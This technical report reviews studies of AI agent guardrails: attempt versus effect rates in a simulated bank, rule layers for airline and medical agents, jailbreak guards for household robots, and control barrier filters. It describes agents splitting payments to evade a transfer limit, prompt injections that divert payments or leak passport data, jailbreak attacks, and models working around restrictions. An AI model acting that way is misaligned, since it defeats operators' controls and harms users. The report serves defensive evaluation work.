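A record of harmful attempts is useful even when the guards stop every one. A test that scores only what happened to the money can't detect masking, because if the bank rejects all forbidden payments, an agent that attempts one in most of its runs looks the same as an agent that never does.

### A bank with a 1,000-dollar limit

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (March 2026), Shasha Yu, Fiona Carroll and Barry Bentley tried to measure the difference between what a model attempts and what takes effect. They simulated a bank that limits each transfer to 1,000 dollars and forbids splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same requests and rules under three conditions. In the first, the models had no tools and could only answer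 in text. In the second, they could make transfers, and the software recorded violations but let them through. In the third, they could still make transfers, but the software blocked violations.

None of the requests came from an attacker. The table shows how often each model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when it had tools.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
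| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Amount must be calculated first | 82% | 57% |
| User claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| User describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama broke no rules for any kind of request. Mistral's text broke rules for 2% of requests that claimed authority, 18% of those with a calculation and 18% of those with an emergency, although the paper's abstract reports that both models complied perfectly in text. Claims of authority and emergencies were meant to pressure the models, but when Llama had tools, it broke the rules less often for these requests than for plain ones.

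In one example tested under all three conditions, the user asked for a transfer of 2,000 dollars, mentioned the limit and called the payment an internal correction. In the text condition, the model refused because the amount was over the limit. When the software let violations through, the model made two transfers of 1,000 dollars. When the software blocked violations, the model tried to send 2,000 dollars at once and failed.

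### An attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%

For requests that required a calculation, Yu and colleagues report an attempt rate of 82% for Llama and an effect rate of 41%. They conclude that blocking suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions. But the effect rate comes from runs without blocking, so blocking can't explain why it is lower than the attempt rate, which comes from runs with blocking.

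The sample sizes suggest another explanation, which is that the percentages may combine runs with and without blocking. The paper reports 50 runs for each combination of model, kind of request and condition, which matches its total of 1,500. But neither 41% nor the table's 63% gives a whole number of runs out of 50. For the comparison of attempts and effects, the paper instead reports 100 runs, which fits the total only if runs with and without blocking are counted together.

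Both percentages could then come from the same result, divided by different numbers of runs. Suppose Llama broke the rules in 41 of the 50 runs with blocking and in 41 of the 50 without it. The rate is 82% in each group, but only the 41 violations without blocking were completed, and they are 41% of all 100 runs. The paper doesn't confirm this, and some transfers may instead have failed for another reason, such as an empty account.

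Split payments make the figures even harder to interpret. Two transfers of 1,000 dollars are each within the limit on single transfers, but together they break the rules. A guard that checked each transfer separately would block neither, and so would record no attempt, because Yu and colleagues define an attempt as a blocked call. They assume that their software detects every violation, so it would have to keep track of earlier transfers to catch split payments. Even then, it may block only the second transfer, after the first 1,000 dollars has gone.

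The 2,000-dollar example casts doubt on whether the runs can be matched. The researchers used settings meant to give the same output for the same input, and the two conditions with tools should differ only after the model makes a transfer. Yet the model's first transfer was 1,000 dollars in one condition and 2,000 in the other. Either something else differed between the conditions, or the output was less repeatable than intended.

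The runs with blocking are still enough to show masking. If the 82% describes them correctly, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in about four-fifths of these runs, and by design none took effect. A report that listed only effects would give Llama the same perfect score as Mistral on plain requests, even though Mistral attempted nothing forbidden there. Within these runs, the gap between Llama's attempts and effects is 82 points, twice the gap in the paper's comparison.

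Yu and colleagues interpret the attempts as intentional and write of persistent misalignment. Many of the violations could also be explained more simply, by an older model copying the requested amount into the payment tool without applying the limit. Which explanation is right matters less to the bank than to someone who wants to know what the model would do elsewhere. The requests were stress tests in a single simulated task, and the researchers expect lower rates in routine use.

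### Rules that make the attempt rate irrelevant

If a bank reliably rejects every forbidden transfer, it may have little reason to care how often the agent attempts one. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) argue that companies with a low tolerance for risk should ask which actions they can rule out, rather than how an agent usually behaves. Their "symbolic guardrails" are rule layers, as this report uses the term. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, ordinary program code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer.

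They examined the written policies for three kinds of agent, which handled airline bookings, a car's voice controls and medical records. By their count, fixed rules could enforce 93 of the 126 safety and security requirements (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks. They then ran the agents with and without such rules. The model's instructions included the policy in both cases, so the violations in the table occurred even though the model had the requirements.

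| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, no rule layer | Tasks completed, no rule layer | Tasks completed, with rule layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, eight dedicated tools | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, general web requests | 39% | 64% | 67% |

In a separate set of medical tasks, simulated users tried to manipulate the agent. 62% of runs contained a violation when the agent used dedicated tools, and 78% did when it used general web requests. These rates may be somewhat too high, because a run also counted as unsafe if the model couldn't supply information that a check needed.

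Hong and colleagues report no violations with the rule layer, but this result follows from the design and was not measured. The software rejects every call that breaks a rule, so they counted violations only in runs where the rules recorded calls without stopping them. *LEANGUARD* reports measured results from customer-service tasks. None of the 1,702 calls its guard stopped took effect, while agents without the guard carried out at least 33 forbidden calls.

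Task completion rose in every comparison in Hong and colleagues' experiments, although for GPT-5 on the airline tasks the gain was one task out of 50. The improvement was statistically clear only for the car and for medical records with dedicated tools. Completion may have risen because the agent could see from the error message which requirement it had broken and try a permitted alternative.

The *LEANGUARD* results also suggest that agents complete more tasks when a guard explains its refusals. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when it explained its refusals and 68.9% when it didn't. Only the 68.9% rate was significantly lower than the rate without the guard. The guard's effect also varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5, so Hong and colleagues' result may not hold for every agent.

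When the rule layer is complete, the middle term in the chain rule, the chance that nothing stops an attempt, is zero. The probability of harm is then zero whatever the attempt rate, so choosing a more careful model wouldn't make the bank safer. A more careful model does help if the guard misses even a few attempts. Suppose a guard misses 1% of forbidden transfers and each run contains at most one attempt. A model that attempts a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs would get one through in about 8 of 1,000 runs, and a model that attempts one in 12% of runs would get one through in about 1 of 1,000.

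That conclusion holds only if the rule covers every action that causes the harm and the software checks every route by which the agent could take such an action. The agent must also have no way to change the check or the records it relies on. For instance, an agent that can edit the owner's name on an airline ticket can get around an ownership check. Where these conditions hold, forbidden attempts waste time and may leave tasks unfinished, but they don't cause the harm that the rule covers.

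### When masked attempts matter

Hong and colleagues found no rule that could reliably enforce the remaining 33 requirements, such as not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. For the medical-records agent, they also left out ten enforceable requirements that needed medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. Their score of zero for that agent therefore covers only the 23 requirements they turned into rules, and the agent could still order a drug in the wrong unit without affecting the score.

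*NOMOS* (2026) shows what can get through such gaps. Its software turns written policies into checks on tool calls, and the researchers tested it with prompt injections in simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The benchmark counted some attacks as successful although no malicious tool call had run. When the researchers checked the flagged attacks, they found that malicious actions had taken effect in only three runs, all in the travel tasks. One run used an agent built on Gemma and two used an agent built on Llama. An injected calendar event got through once with each model because the rule was weaker than the policy clause behind it. In the other Llama run, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the policy didn't forbid.

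The benchmark's flags also missed some harm in the banking tasks, where injected instructions diverted payments to payees the user already knew. The invoice agent's rule layer, which approves small payments to known suppliers, could allow the same thing. A high rate of such attempts by the model would indicate a risk of harm that the rules don't cover.

Blocked attempts also matter when the model could get the same result another way. A programming agent that can run arbitrary commands has many more ways to do this than an airline agent that can only look up, change and cancel bookings, and a rule often can't determine in advance what a command will do. The *LEANGUARD* software stops calls whose effects it can't determine, including shell commands. This prevents the model from using those commands to get around a block, but it also stops legitimate work that needs them. Most programming agents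 would be of little use under such a rule, so their developers have to use a more permissive one and accept some risk that the model will find a way around it.

A guard may also fail or lose its power to block. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested agents with a guard whose alarms either stopped the run or were only logged. Attacks succeeded in 10.8% of runs when the alarms stopped the run and in 48.3% when they were only logged. Blocking also changed how the models compared. With blocking on, attacks succeeded in 0.9% of runs for Grok-4 and in none for Claude Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. With blocking off, they succeeded in 26.4% of runs for Grok-4 and 42.7% for Claude Haiku. The results with blocking on would not have shown a buyer which agent would do more damage if the guard failed.

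There is little reason to expect a period of blocking to make the model more careful, since Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable deterrent effect of blocking on attempts.

Finally, someone may use the same model in another product, such as a medical one, where the airline's rules don't protect patients. In Hong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 broke enforceable requirements in at least a fifth of runs in all three settings. But the attempt rate in one product is only a rough guide to the rate in another. On the same medical tasks, GPT-5's rate was 39% with general web requests and 23% with dedicated tools. A company that reuses the model needs to know that the old guard was stopping attempts, and to measure the attempt rate again with its own tools.

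### What a guard's log can reveal

Operators can still see what a model attempts if the guard logs the calls it blocks, and the log can reveal attempts that no chat test would find. Llama's text answers in the bank experiment showed no sign of a problem, but a log of its blocked transfers would have shown one within a few runs. On this view, the fault lies with testers who publish only the effect rate. Collecting the log also takes little extra work, because the guard already inspects each call.

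The log can also show how the model responds to a block. *AgentLTL* (2026) records whether a model repeats a call after a warning or abandons it. Even for the type of rule with the most repeats, models repeated the call only about 4% of the time. However, only an equivalent call counts as a repeat, so a model that responded to a blocked transfer of 2,000 dollars by making two transfers of 1,000 would count as having abandoned the call, even though it had broken the rule against splitting transfers.

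Guards can block authorised calls, so counting blocks can overstate how often a model attempts harm. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two guards on the same six assistants, with 1,242 harmless runs for each guard. One guard blocked 32 calls, all of them unauthorised. The other, which held some calls until the agent had completed steps such as asking for confirmation, blocked 374, of which only 52 were unauthorised. Of the 322 authorised calls it blocked, 175 went through later and 147 never did. Counting every block as a harmful attempt would suggest that the assistants attempted harm about twelve times as often under the second guard.

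The mistaken blocks also made harmless runs more likely to fail. The 147 calls that never went through came from 101 runs, and 100 of those runs failed. In total, 174 harmless runs failed with this guard, compared with 91 without one.

The log also doesn't flag harmful actions that the guard doesn't recognise. If a rule never treats a payment to a known supplier as suspicious, the log records a diverted payment as an ordinary approval. Separate monitoring can find some of these cases. In its internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Its July card had reported the same for Opus 5. Both models did this to finish the user's task rather than to pursue their own goals.

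### What a test report should list

Neither the attempt rate nor the effect rate is enough by itself, so a report on an agent system should list four things.

| Item | What to count |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Forbidden actions the model tried, whether or not anything stopped them, and the share of runs with at least one |
| Blocks | Actions the guard stopped, with forbidden and permitted actions listed separately, and what the agent did next |
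| Effects | Forbidden changes found in the environment after the run, including harm that no rule covers |
| Failed tasks | Legitimate tasks the agent didn't complete, with and without the guard |

Testers need a way to identify attempts that doesn't rely on the guard's own verdicts, because otherwise any attempt the guard misses is also left out of the attempt rate. They should also include some runs in which the guard only records what it would have stopped. Those runs show what the model does when nothing interrupts it, while the runs with blocking show how it responds to a refusal and whether the guard itself causes harm. Counting failed tasks would expose a guard like the one with inverted predictions, which looked safe because it stopped nearly all work.

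Each rate also needs a stated unit, such as per response or per run, because an event that occurs independently in 0.01% of responses will occur in about 1% of runs with 100 responses.

The counts should also come from the same runs, so that readers can check them against each other. For any set of runs,

forbidden attempts = attempts blocked + attempts that took effect + attempts that failed for another reason

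In the bank experiment, such counts for the runs without blocking would settle what the 41% means. If about half of Llama's forbidden transfers failed for another reason, the last term would include them. If that term were zero, every attempt in those runs would have taken effect, and the lower figure would need another explanation, such as the denominator.

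## Guards on a simulated household robot

A household robot may cause no harm because its planner refuses, a guard intervenes, or the robot is too clumsy to finish the task. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested planners without a guard, so only refusal or clumsiness could prevent harm. It ran nine agent designs, all with GPT-4 as the planner, on 450 hazardous and 300 safe tasks in a simulated home.

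When a hazardous instruction explicitly named the objects and actions, the most cautious design refused 10% of the time, and most designs never refused. CoELA, which never refused, did the intended damage in only 16% of tasks, the lowest share among the nine designs. The simulator could carry out just a third of the steps CoELA planned.

To separate caution from clumsiness, Yin and colleagues compared hazardous tasks with safe ones of similar length. If θ is the share of safe tasks an agent completes and α is the chance that it recognises a danger and deliberately fails, then

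P(harm, if the agent doesn't refuse) = θ × (1 − α)

This assumes that the two kinds of task are equally difficult and that skill and caution are independent. Under those assumptions, poor planning prevented more harm in all nine designs than refusals and deliberate failures combined.

Such protection disappears when someone installs a better planner. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 models on tasks such as putting down a knife with a child nearby. Llama-3.2-3B produced workable plans for 0.5% of the harder tasks, so its plans could be both workable and dangerous for at most 0.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning produced workable plans for 99.3%, and its plans were both workable and dangerous for 43%. A test that counted only workable, dangerous plans would have made Llama look far safer,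 even though DeepSeek avoided the danger more often (in 57% of tasks, compared with 41% for Llama) when the researchers ignored whether plans would work.

### Six guards on one agent

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added guards to this kind of test, attaching six in turn to the same simulated agent. The researchers took 300 unsafe and 300 safe instructions from SafeAgentBench and applied five attacks to the unsafe ones: three variants of BadRobot, plus POEX and RoboPAIR. They ran everything with GPT-4o as the planner and again with DeepSeek-V3.2.

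The guards check for safety at different stages of a task. MADRA has several language models debate the instruction before planning starts. RoboGuard checks the finished plan. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each action just before the robot performs it. AgentSpec uses fixed rules, while RoboSafe uses rules that a language model writes during the run. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained classifiers, which the researchers tested on instructions and on plans, with and without the robot's camera image.

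Wang and colleagues report two safety measures. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the guard never intervenes. The hazard rate, an effect rate, is the share in which the harm occurs in the simulator. Where a task has a defined end state, such as a broken vase, a program checks for it. For the other tasks, a judge based on GPT-4o uses the record of the robot's actions to decide whether the harm occurred.

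| Guard | Bypass rate, GPT-4o | Hazard rate, GPT-4o | Hazard rate, DeepSeek | False alarms on safe tasks, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74% | 41.91% | – |
| RoboSafe | 7.24% | 5.75% | 15.07% | 74.92% |
| MADRA | 22.08% | 13.41% | 24.60% | 5.67% |
| EMBGuard, instruction only | 33.07% | 19.72% | 17.47% | 18.06% |
| Llama Guard, instruction only | 40.00% | 20.10% | 17.69% | 2.68% |
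| RoboGuard | 82.05% | 23.85% | 23.70% | 3.34% |
| EMBGuard, plan and image | 66.23% | 31.15% | 27.27% | 18.12% |
| AgentSpec | 80.47% | 35.55% | 31.56% | 3.68% |

When a guard checks plans or actions, some bypasses are correct because the planner has already refused or produced something harmless, so the bypass rate is not a miss rate. Without a guard, 47.74% of runs with GPT-4o ended in harm. A guard that stopped exactly those runs would have a hazard rate of zero but a bypass rate of 52%.

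The ranking of the two planners reverses when a guard is added, as it did for the invented Models A and B. DeepSeek does less harm than GPT-4o without a guard, but 2.6 times as much with RoboSafe and 1.8 times as much with MADRA. Wang and colleagues suggest that MADRA did worse with DeepSeek because some attacks adapt to the planner. But MADRA's bypass rate also doubled under one of the BadRobot variants, which is a fixed template. MADRA checks the instruction before the planner receives it, so changing only the planner shouldn't affect MADRA's result on the same text. The models that run MADRA's debate may have changed along with the planner. If so, the reversal with MADRA reflects a different guard as well as a different planner.

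### More bypasses but less harm

RoboGuard looks worse than EMBGuard with plans and images on bypass rate (82.05% compared with 66.23%) but better on hazard rate (23.85% compared with 31.15%). RoboGuard cut the harm in half, while EMBGuard cut it by about a third.

A bypass doesn't always lead to harm, partly because the agent sometimes fails to carry out the task. Without a guard or an attack, it completed only 64.77% of the safe tasks. If unsafe tasks are equally difficult, the formula from SafeAgentBench implies that an agent with perfect skill but the same caution would cause harm in 47.74 ÷ 64.77 ≈ 74% of the unguarded runs. The measured hazard rates could therefore rise with a better planner, even if the guard stayed the same. Both guards were tested with the same agent, so its failures don't explain why RoboGuard did better than EMBGuard.

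Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to replanning. The run ends if EMBGuard rejects a plan, but if RoboGuard flags one, the planner receives the objection and writes another plan, which may be harmless.

This explanation doesn't fit their definition of a bypass. If RoboGuard never intervened in 82.05% of runs, it can have triggered replanning in at most 17.95%, yet the hazard rate fell by 23.89 points. The mismatch is larger with DeepSeek, where RoboGuard can have intervened in at most 7.33% of runs but the hazard rate fell by 18.21 points. No other guard in the study has this problem. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted a run as a bypass if RoboGuard rejected the first plan but accepted a later one. In that case, the 82.05% mostly reflects how rarely RoboGuard ended a run and is weak evidence of how many dangerous plans it missed.

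For guards other than RoboGuard, the bypass rate predicts the order of the hazard rates well. Wang and colleagues tested twelve configurations, counting versions with different inputs separately. With GPT-4o, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.87 for all twelve and 0.96 without RoboGuard. A buyer could have used either measure to choose among the other guards, but RoboGuard ranked last by bypass rate and seventh by hazard rate.

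Replanning also depends on the information the guard gives the planner. In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave planners a guard's description of a hazard and compared their next action with one that people had chosen. The actions matched 90.4% of the time when the guard correctly identified both the hazard and the type of risk, and 28.4% of the time when it got both wrong.

Harm can also occur after a guard intervenes. Under the POEX attack with GPT-4o, RoboSafe's hazard rate (4.35%) exceeded its bypass rate (4.01%), so at least one run ended in harm even though the guard had intervened. A guard that checks actions one at a time may intervene only after the robot has carried out part of a dangerous sequence.

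### How RoboGuard checks a plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail with two stages. In the first, a trusted language model turns general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings, using a scene graph, which is a map of objects and places and how they are connected. The model doesn't receive the user's request, so a jailbreak in that request can't influence it directly. The judge in Claude Code has similar protection from hostile text in tool outputs.

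The language model writes the specific rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Suppose a general rule forbids blocking emergency exits, and the map shows that region 4 lies in front of one. The specific rule could then be

always (not parked in region 4)

A rule with "until" can control the order of actions, for instance by forbidding the robot to leave the kitchen until the stove is off.

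In RoboGuard's second stage, ordinary software checks the proposed plan against the formulas that the language model wrote. If the plan conflicts with the formulas, the software keeps only as much of the user's plan as they allow.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the plans this stage approves satisfy the formulas, but not that the formulas cover every danger. If the map leaves out the exit, or the language model writes a rule for the wrong region, the robot can block the exit with a plan that passes every check.

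In the RoboGuard paper's simulated tests, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3% to 2.3%. On a real robot, the share fell from 100% to zero. In the later benchmark, however, RoboGuard stopped only about half of the harm.

The different measures can't explain RoboGuard's weaker result in the later test. The original tests counted unsafe plans that the robot executed, while the later one counted actual harm. An unsafe plan that fails in practice does no harm, so the later measure should have favoured RoboGuard.

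The difference in tasks is a more plausible reason. The original system was a mobile robot with three general rules, and its tests covered seven kinds of unsafe behaviour. The household agent has 17 kinds of action, and its unsafe instructions cover ten types of hazard, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. Rules written for a robot that drives around and inspects things may not cover putting a fork in a microwave. The planners and attacks also differed, and the benchmark doesn't show how much each change mattered.

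RoboGuard's low false-alarm rate held up better in the later test. Ravichandran and colleagues found no loss of performance on safe tasks, but they tried only ten, and even with no false alarms the true rate could have been as high as about 26%. The later test used 300 safe instructions and found a false-alarm rate of 3.34% with DeepSeek as the planner.

Other hazards may need more rules. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 categories of harm from robots, from excessive force to secret recording and theft. It pairs harmful goals with harmless ones in the same scene, so a defence can't score well by rejecting everything. But it scores the model's output rather than what happens in a simulator, so clumsy execution doesn't lower the measured risk.

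Several of RoboGuard's designers have since argued for layered protection that accounts for the robot's surroundings (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Beyond alignment*, 2026). None of the six guards in the household benchmark limits the robot's speed or force, which is the job of its controller.

### The price of RoboSafe's low hazard rate

RoboSafe had the lowest hazard rate with both planners, but with GPT-4o it also intervened in 91.00% of the safe tasks. The agent completed 11.33% of the safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guard. With AgentSpec, the agent completed 63.76% of them. AgentSpec raised false alarms in only 3.36%, but it prevented only about a quarter of the harm.

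RoboSafe barely distinguished between safe and unsafe instructions here. It intervened in 92.76% of the unsafe runs, hardly more often than in the safe ones. A guard that stopped 91% of all runs at random, before the robot moved, would have left a hazard rate of about 4.3%, below RoboSafe's 5.75%. The agent would then have completed about 6% of the safe tasks, roughly half as many as with RoboSafe. RoboSafe's choice of when to intervene therefore preserved some useful work, but it doesn't explain the low hazard rate.

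In *RoboSafe* (2025), the guard's designers reported that agents with the guard completed 89% of safe tasks on average, compared with about 96% without it. Under a jailbreak, agents with the guard carried out about 5% of the hazardous tasks. The two studies agree closely on RoboSafe's protection but not on how much it reduces the completion of safe tasks, although both used SafeAgentBench tasks and GPT-4o as a planner.

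The two studies built different agents around the planner. The original study's agents observed the home again after each action and could adjust, while the later study's agent planned all its actions at the start. The original agents were also much better at ordinary tasks. RoboSafe judges each action by the current scene and the previous steps, so a less capable agent might trigger more alarms. Neither study tests this, and differences in how the researchers set up the guard could also matter.

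Their measurements of delay also differ. The original paper reports that the time to check and carry out an action increased from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds. In the later benchmark, safe tasks took 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe and GPT-4o as without a guard, and 20.40 times as long with DeepSeek. Part of the difference arises because the original paper timed actions, while the benchmark timed whole tasks. RoboSafe itself took 22.81 seconds per safe task with GPT-4o, compared with 9.72 for MADRA, 7.59 for RoboGuard and almost no time for AgentSpec. The two classifiers took less than a second.

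The ratios can also make a guard that blocks often look faster than it is, because a blocked run ends early. EMBGuard's text-only check of instructions had a ratio of 0.96, which would mean it made the robot faster. For a robot in use, the time a guard adds to each permitted task matters more than these ratios.

Wang and colleagues combine these results in a ranking that gives equal weight to two measures of defence, two of usability and one of speed. The instructions-only version of Llama Guard ranks first with both planners, and RoboSafe ranks last. A hospital might care more about preventing burns than about avoiding delays, but it would still have little use for a robot that completes one task in nine.

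### Why camera images weakened two guards

Adding the robot's camera image to the text made both Llama Guard and EMBGuard intervene less often. When the guards checked plans from GPT-4o, Llama Guard's bypass rate rose from 44.42% to 66.11% and EMBGuard's from 38.04% to 66.23%, and hazard rates also rose. The same happened when the guards checked instructions, and when DeepSeek was the planner.

False alarms fell at the same time, from 21.67% to 11.71% for Llama Guard and from 31.10% to 19.40% for EMBGuard. The images therefore made the guards more lenient in general, and the remaining question is whether they also made them worse at telling safe from unsafe runs. Signal detection theory separates the two effects with a measure called d′:

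d′ = z(share of unsafe runs stopped) − z(share of safe runs stopped)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means that the guard doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of run. By this calculation, which isn't in the paper, d′ fell from 0.92 to 0.77 for Llama Guard and from 0.80 to 0.44 for EMBGuard. The images seem to have reduced discrimination as well as caution, especially in EMBGuard.

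Wang and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the camera shows mostly harmless household content, which may outweigh the signs of danger in the text. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by replacing the image with a blank one.

EMBGuard's training suggests a more specific reason. Choi and colleagues trained it on pairs of images and actions to recognise physical hazards, not jailbreaks. For example, watering a plant counts as dangerous if a power strip lies below it and safe if the strip is gone. A model trained this way learns that an ordinary-looking scene can make an action acceptable. This is useful for accidents, but less so when the instruction itself is dangerous, such as an order to smash something. Llama Guard had no such training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

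EMBGuard also had trouble with images in its developers' own test. On 329 real photographs, its larger version correctly judged whether an action was risky in 54.3% of cases, while people were right 85.6% of the time on a sample of the same photographs. Choi and colleagues assume that the picture shows every relevant hazard, although a lit stove may be outside the camera's view.

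## Motion limits around a robot's planner

A controller beneath the planner can limit how fast a robot moves and how close it comes to a person without processing the instruction or evaluating the plan. This is the strongest form of the view that nobody has to trust the model. If engineers have proved the controller correct and the planner can't override it, a jailbroken or mistaken planner can't drive the arm into anyone. The risk of collision then no longer depends on how often the planner attempts a dangerous motion, just as with a complete software rule.

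### A trusted controller beneath an untrusted one

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and its best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller runs the system, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A simple safe controller handles situations that could become dangerous, and a monitor switches between the two. Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running.

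According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the untrusted part can be a neural network, complex software or a human pilot. Its example is Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. When a crash is imminent, the system takes over and performs a preset roll and pull, whatever the pilot's reason for flying that course. A robot's monitor can likewise work without information about why a language model commanded an arm movement.

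The proof of safety then depends on the monitor and the safe controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a provably safe controller can be hard to build. An aircraft, for example, can't stop to stay safe as a robot arm often can. The paper's alternative tolerates faults in both controllers, because a decision module checks for danger by simulation or by calculating which states the system could reach. The module and its model of the physical system must still be correct.

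Tests of the untrusted planner are still useful in such designs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex-style layer for systems built on large AI models, and uses tests before deployment to find failure modes and set the monitor's thresholds. Engineers could then use a poor test result to decide where the monitor has to be strict, even if the result didn't rule out using the planner.

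### The safe set and the nearest permitted command

A Simplex monitor replaces one controller with another. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h of the robot's state x, which engineers choose so that h is positive or zero when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. The safe set contains every state with

h(x) ≥ 0

To keep the robot in this set, the controller permits only commands that satisfy

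dh/dt ≥ −a × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge of the safe set it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0) × e^(−at), which never drops below zero.

Suppose h is the distance between a robot and a person standing still, the distance is 0.5 m and a is 1 per second. If the robot approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at v, so the condition becomes

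−v ≥ −1 × 0.5, or v ≤ 0.5 m/s

If the planner commands 1.2 m/s, the controller cuts this to 0.5 m/s, whatever the language model outputs. The limit falls in proportion to the distance, so at 0.25 m it is 0.25 m/s. Without the limit, the robot would hit the person in about 0.4 seconds, but with it the robot is still 18 cm away after one second and 7 cm away after two. Most engineers would want a margin. If h is the distance minus 20 cm, the initial limit is 0.3 m/s and the robot never comes closer than 20 cm.

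The part that makes the correction is called a safety filter. It solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

choose the command u that minimises ‖u − u_planner‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −a × h

The filter picks the permitted command nearest to the planner's command. If the planner commands 1.2 m/s towards the person and 0.4 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach to 0.5 m/s and keeps the sideways speed at 0.4 m/s. It doesn't change a command that already satisfies the condition, so it has no effect when the robot is far from everyone.

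### What the guarantee assumes

The calculated speed limit is only as accurate as the measured distance. If the person's hand is 0.3 m away but the sensors report 0.5 m, the filter allows 0.5 m/s when the limit should be 0.3 m/s. If the sensors don't detect the hand at all, the filter sets no limit for it.

The filter also needs a correct model of how the robot moves. The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² needs 0.24 m to stop, so at a distance of 0.2 m it will hit the person even if it brakes fully. To allow for this, engineers can subtract the stopping distance from h:

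h = distance − v² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Finally, the limit works only if a permitted command exists. If the person in the example walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the condition requires the robot to retreat at 1 m/s. A robot with its back to a wall can't do that, so it has no safe command and the limit can't protect the person.

### Collisions with and without a filter

In *VLPSA* (2026), Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology tested such filters on π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into motion commands. The model had learned its tasks without safety training. The researchers ran it in SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles near the objects or along the robot's path.

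The paper compares two filters. The first, from *VLSA* (2025), which also introduced SafeLIBERO, protects only the robot's hand, and only from the obstacle it is most likely to hit. The new filter, VLPSA, protects the whole arm and any object it holds, using a three-dimensional map of occupied space. Each row of the table covers 1,600 runs. The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's figures.

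| Filter | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision | No collision, but task not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| VLSA | 27.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 23.3% | 52.2% | 38.0% | 38.7% |
| VLPSA | 8.8% | 55.5% | 52.1% | 39.1% |

Both filters made the robot safer and more useful, partly because a collision often ruins the task. The robot had a third as many collisions with VLPSA as with VLSA, but it completed about the same share of tasks without a collision. So where VLPSA prevented a collision that VLSA would have allowed, the robot mostly still didn't finish the task. Leaving a task unfinished to avoid a collision is worthwhile if the obstacle is a person, but not if it is a cardboard box.

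The average doesn't show that VLPSA reduced completion from 49.5% to 39.0% on tasks that varied the object to pick up, although completion without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. In some failed runs, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the model then tried to grasp an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In others, the robot needed a long detour, but the model kept choosing the direct route. The filter thus changes the situations the model faces, much as a blocked tool call changes what an agent does next. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether the model that is safest without a filter would also be safest with one.

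If the guarantee had held in every run, VLPSA would have had no collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues trace the remaining 8.8% to broken assumptions. Some obstacles never came into view, and some objects slipped in the robot's grip, so their real positions no longer matched the ones the filter used. In other runs, the simulator registered contact with an invisible outline around an object, and the resulting forces kept the arm from following its commanded speed. The version that ignored held objects used the same mathematics and map but had nearly three times as many collisions, which shows how much depends on describing the robot correctly.

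The researchers' collision count somewhat favours VLPSA. They excluded contacts between invisible outlines when the visible objects didn't touch and the obstacle didn't move, which removed 59% of VLPSA's recorded collisions but only 11% of those without a filter. Their main comparisons came out the same under the benchmark's original criterion, which counted a collision whenever an obstacle moved by more than 1 mm. The simulator also gave both filters information they wouldn't have in a real kitchen. Both received noiseless sensor data, and VLSA also received the identity of the obstacle to avoid.

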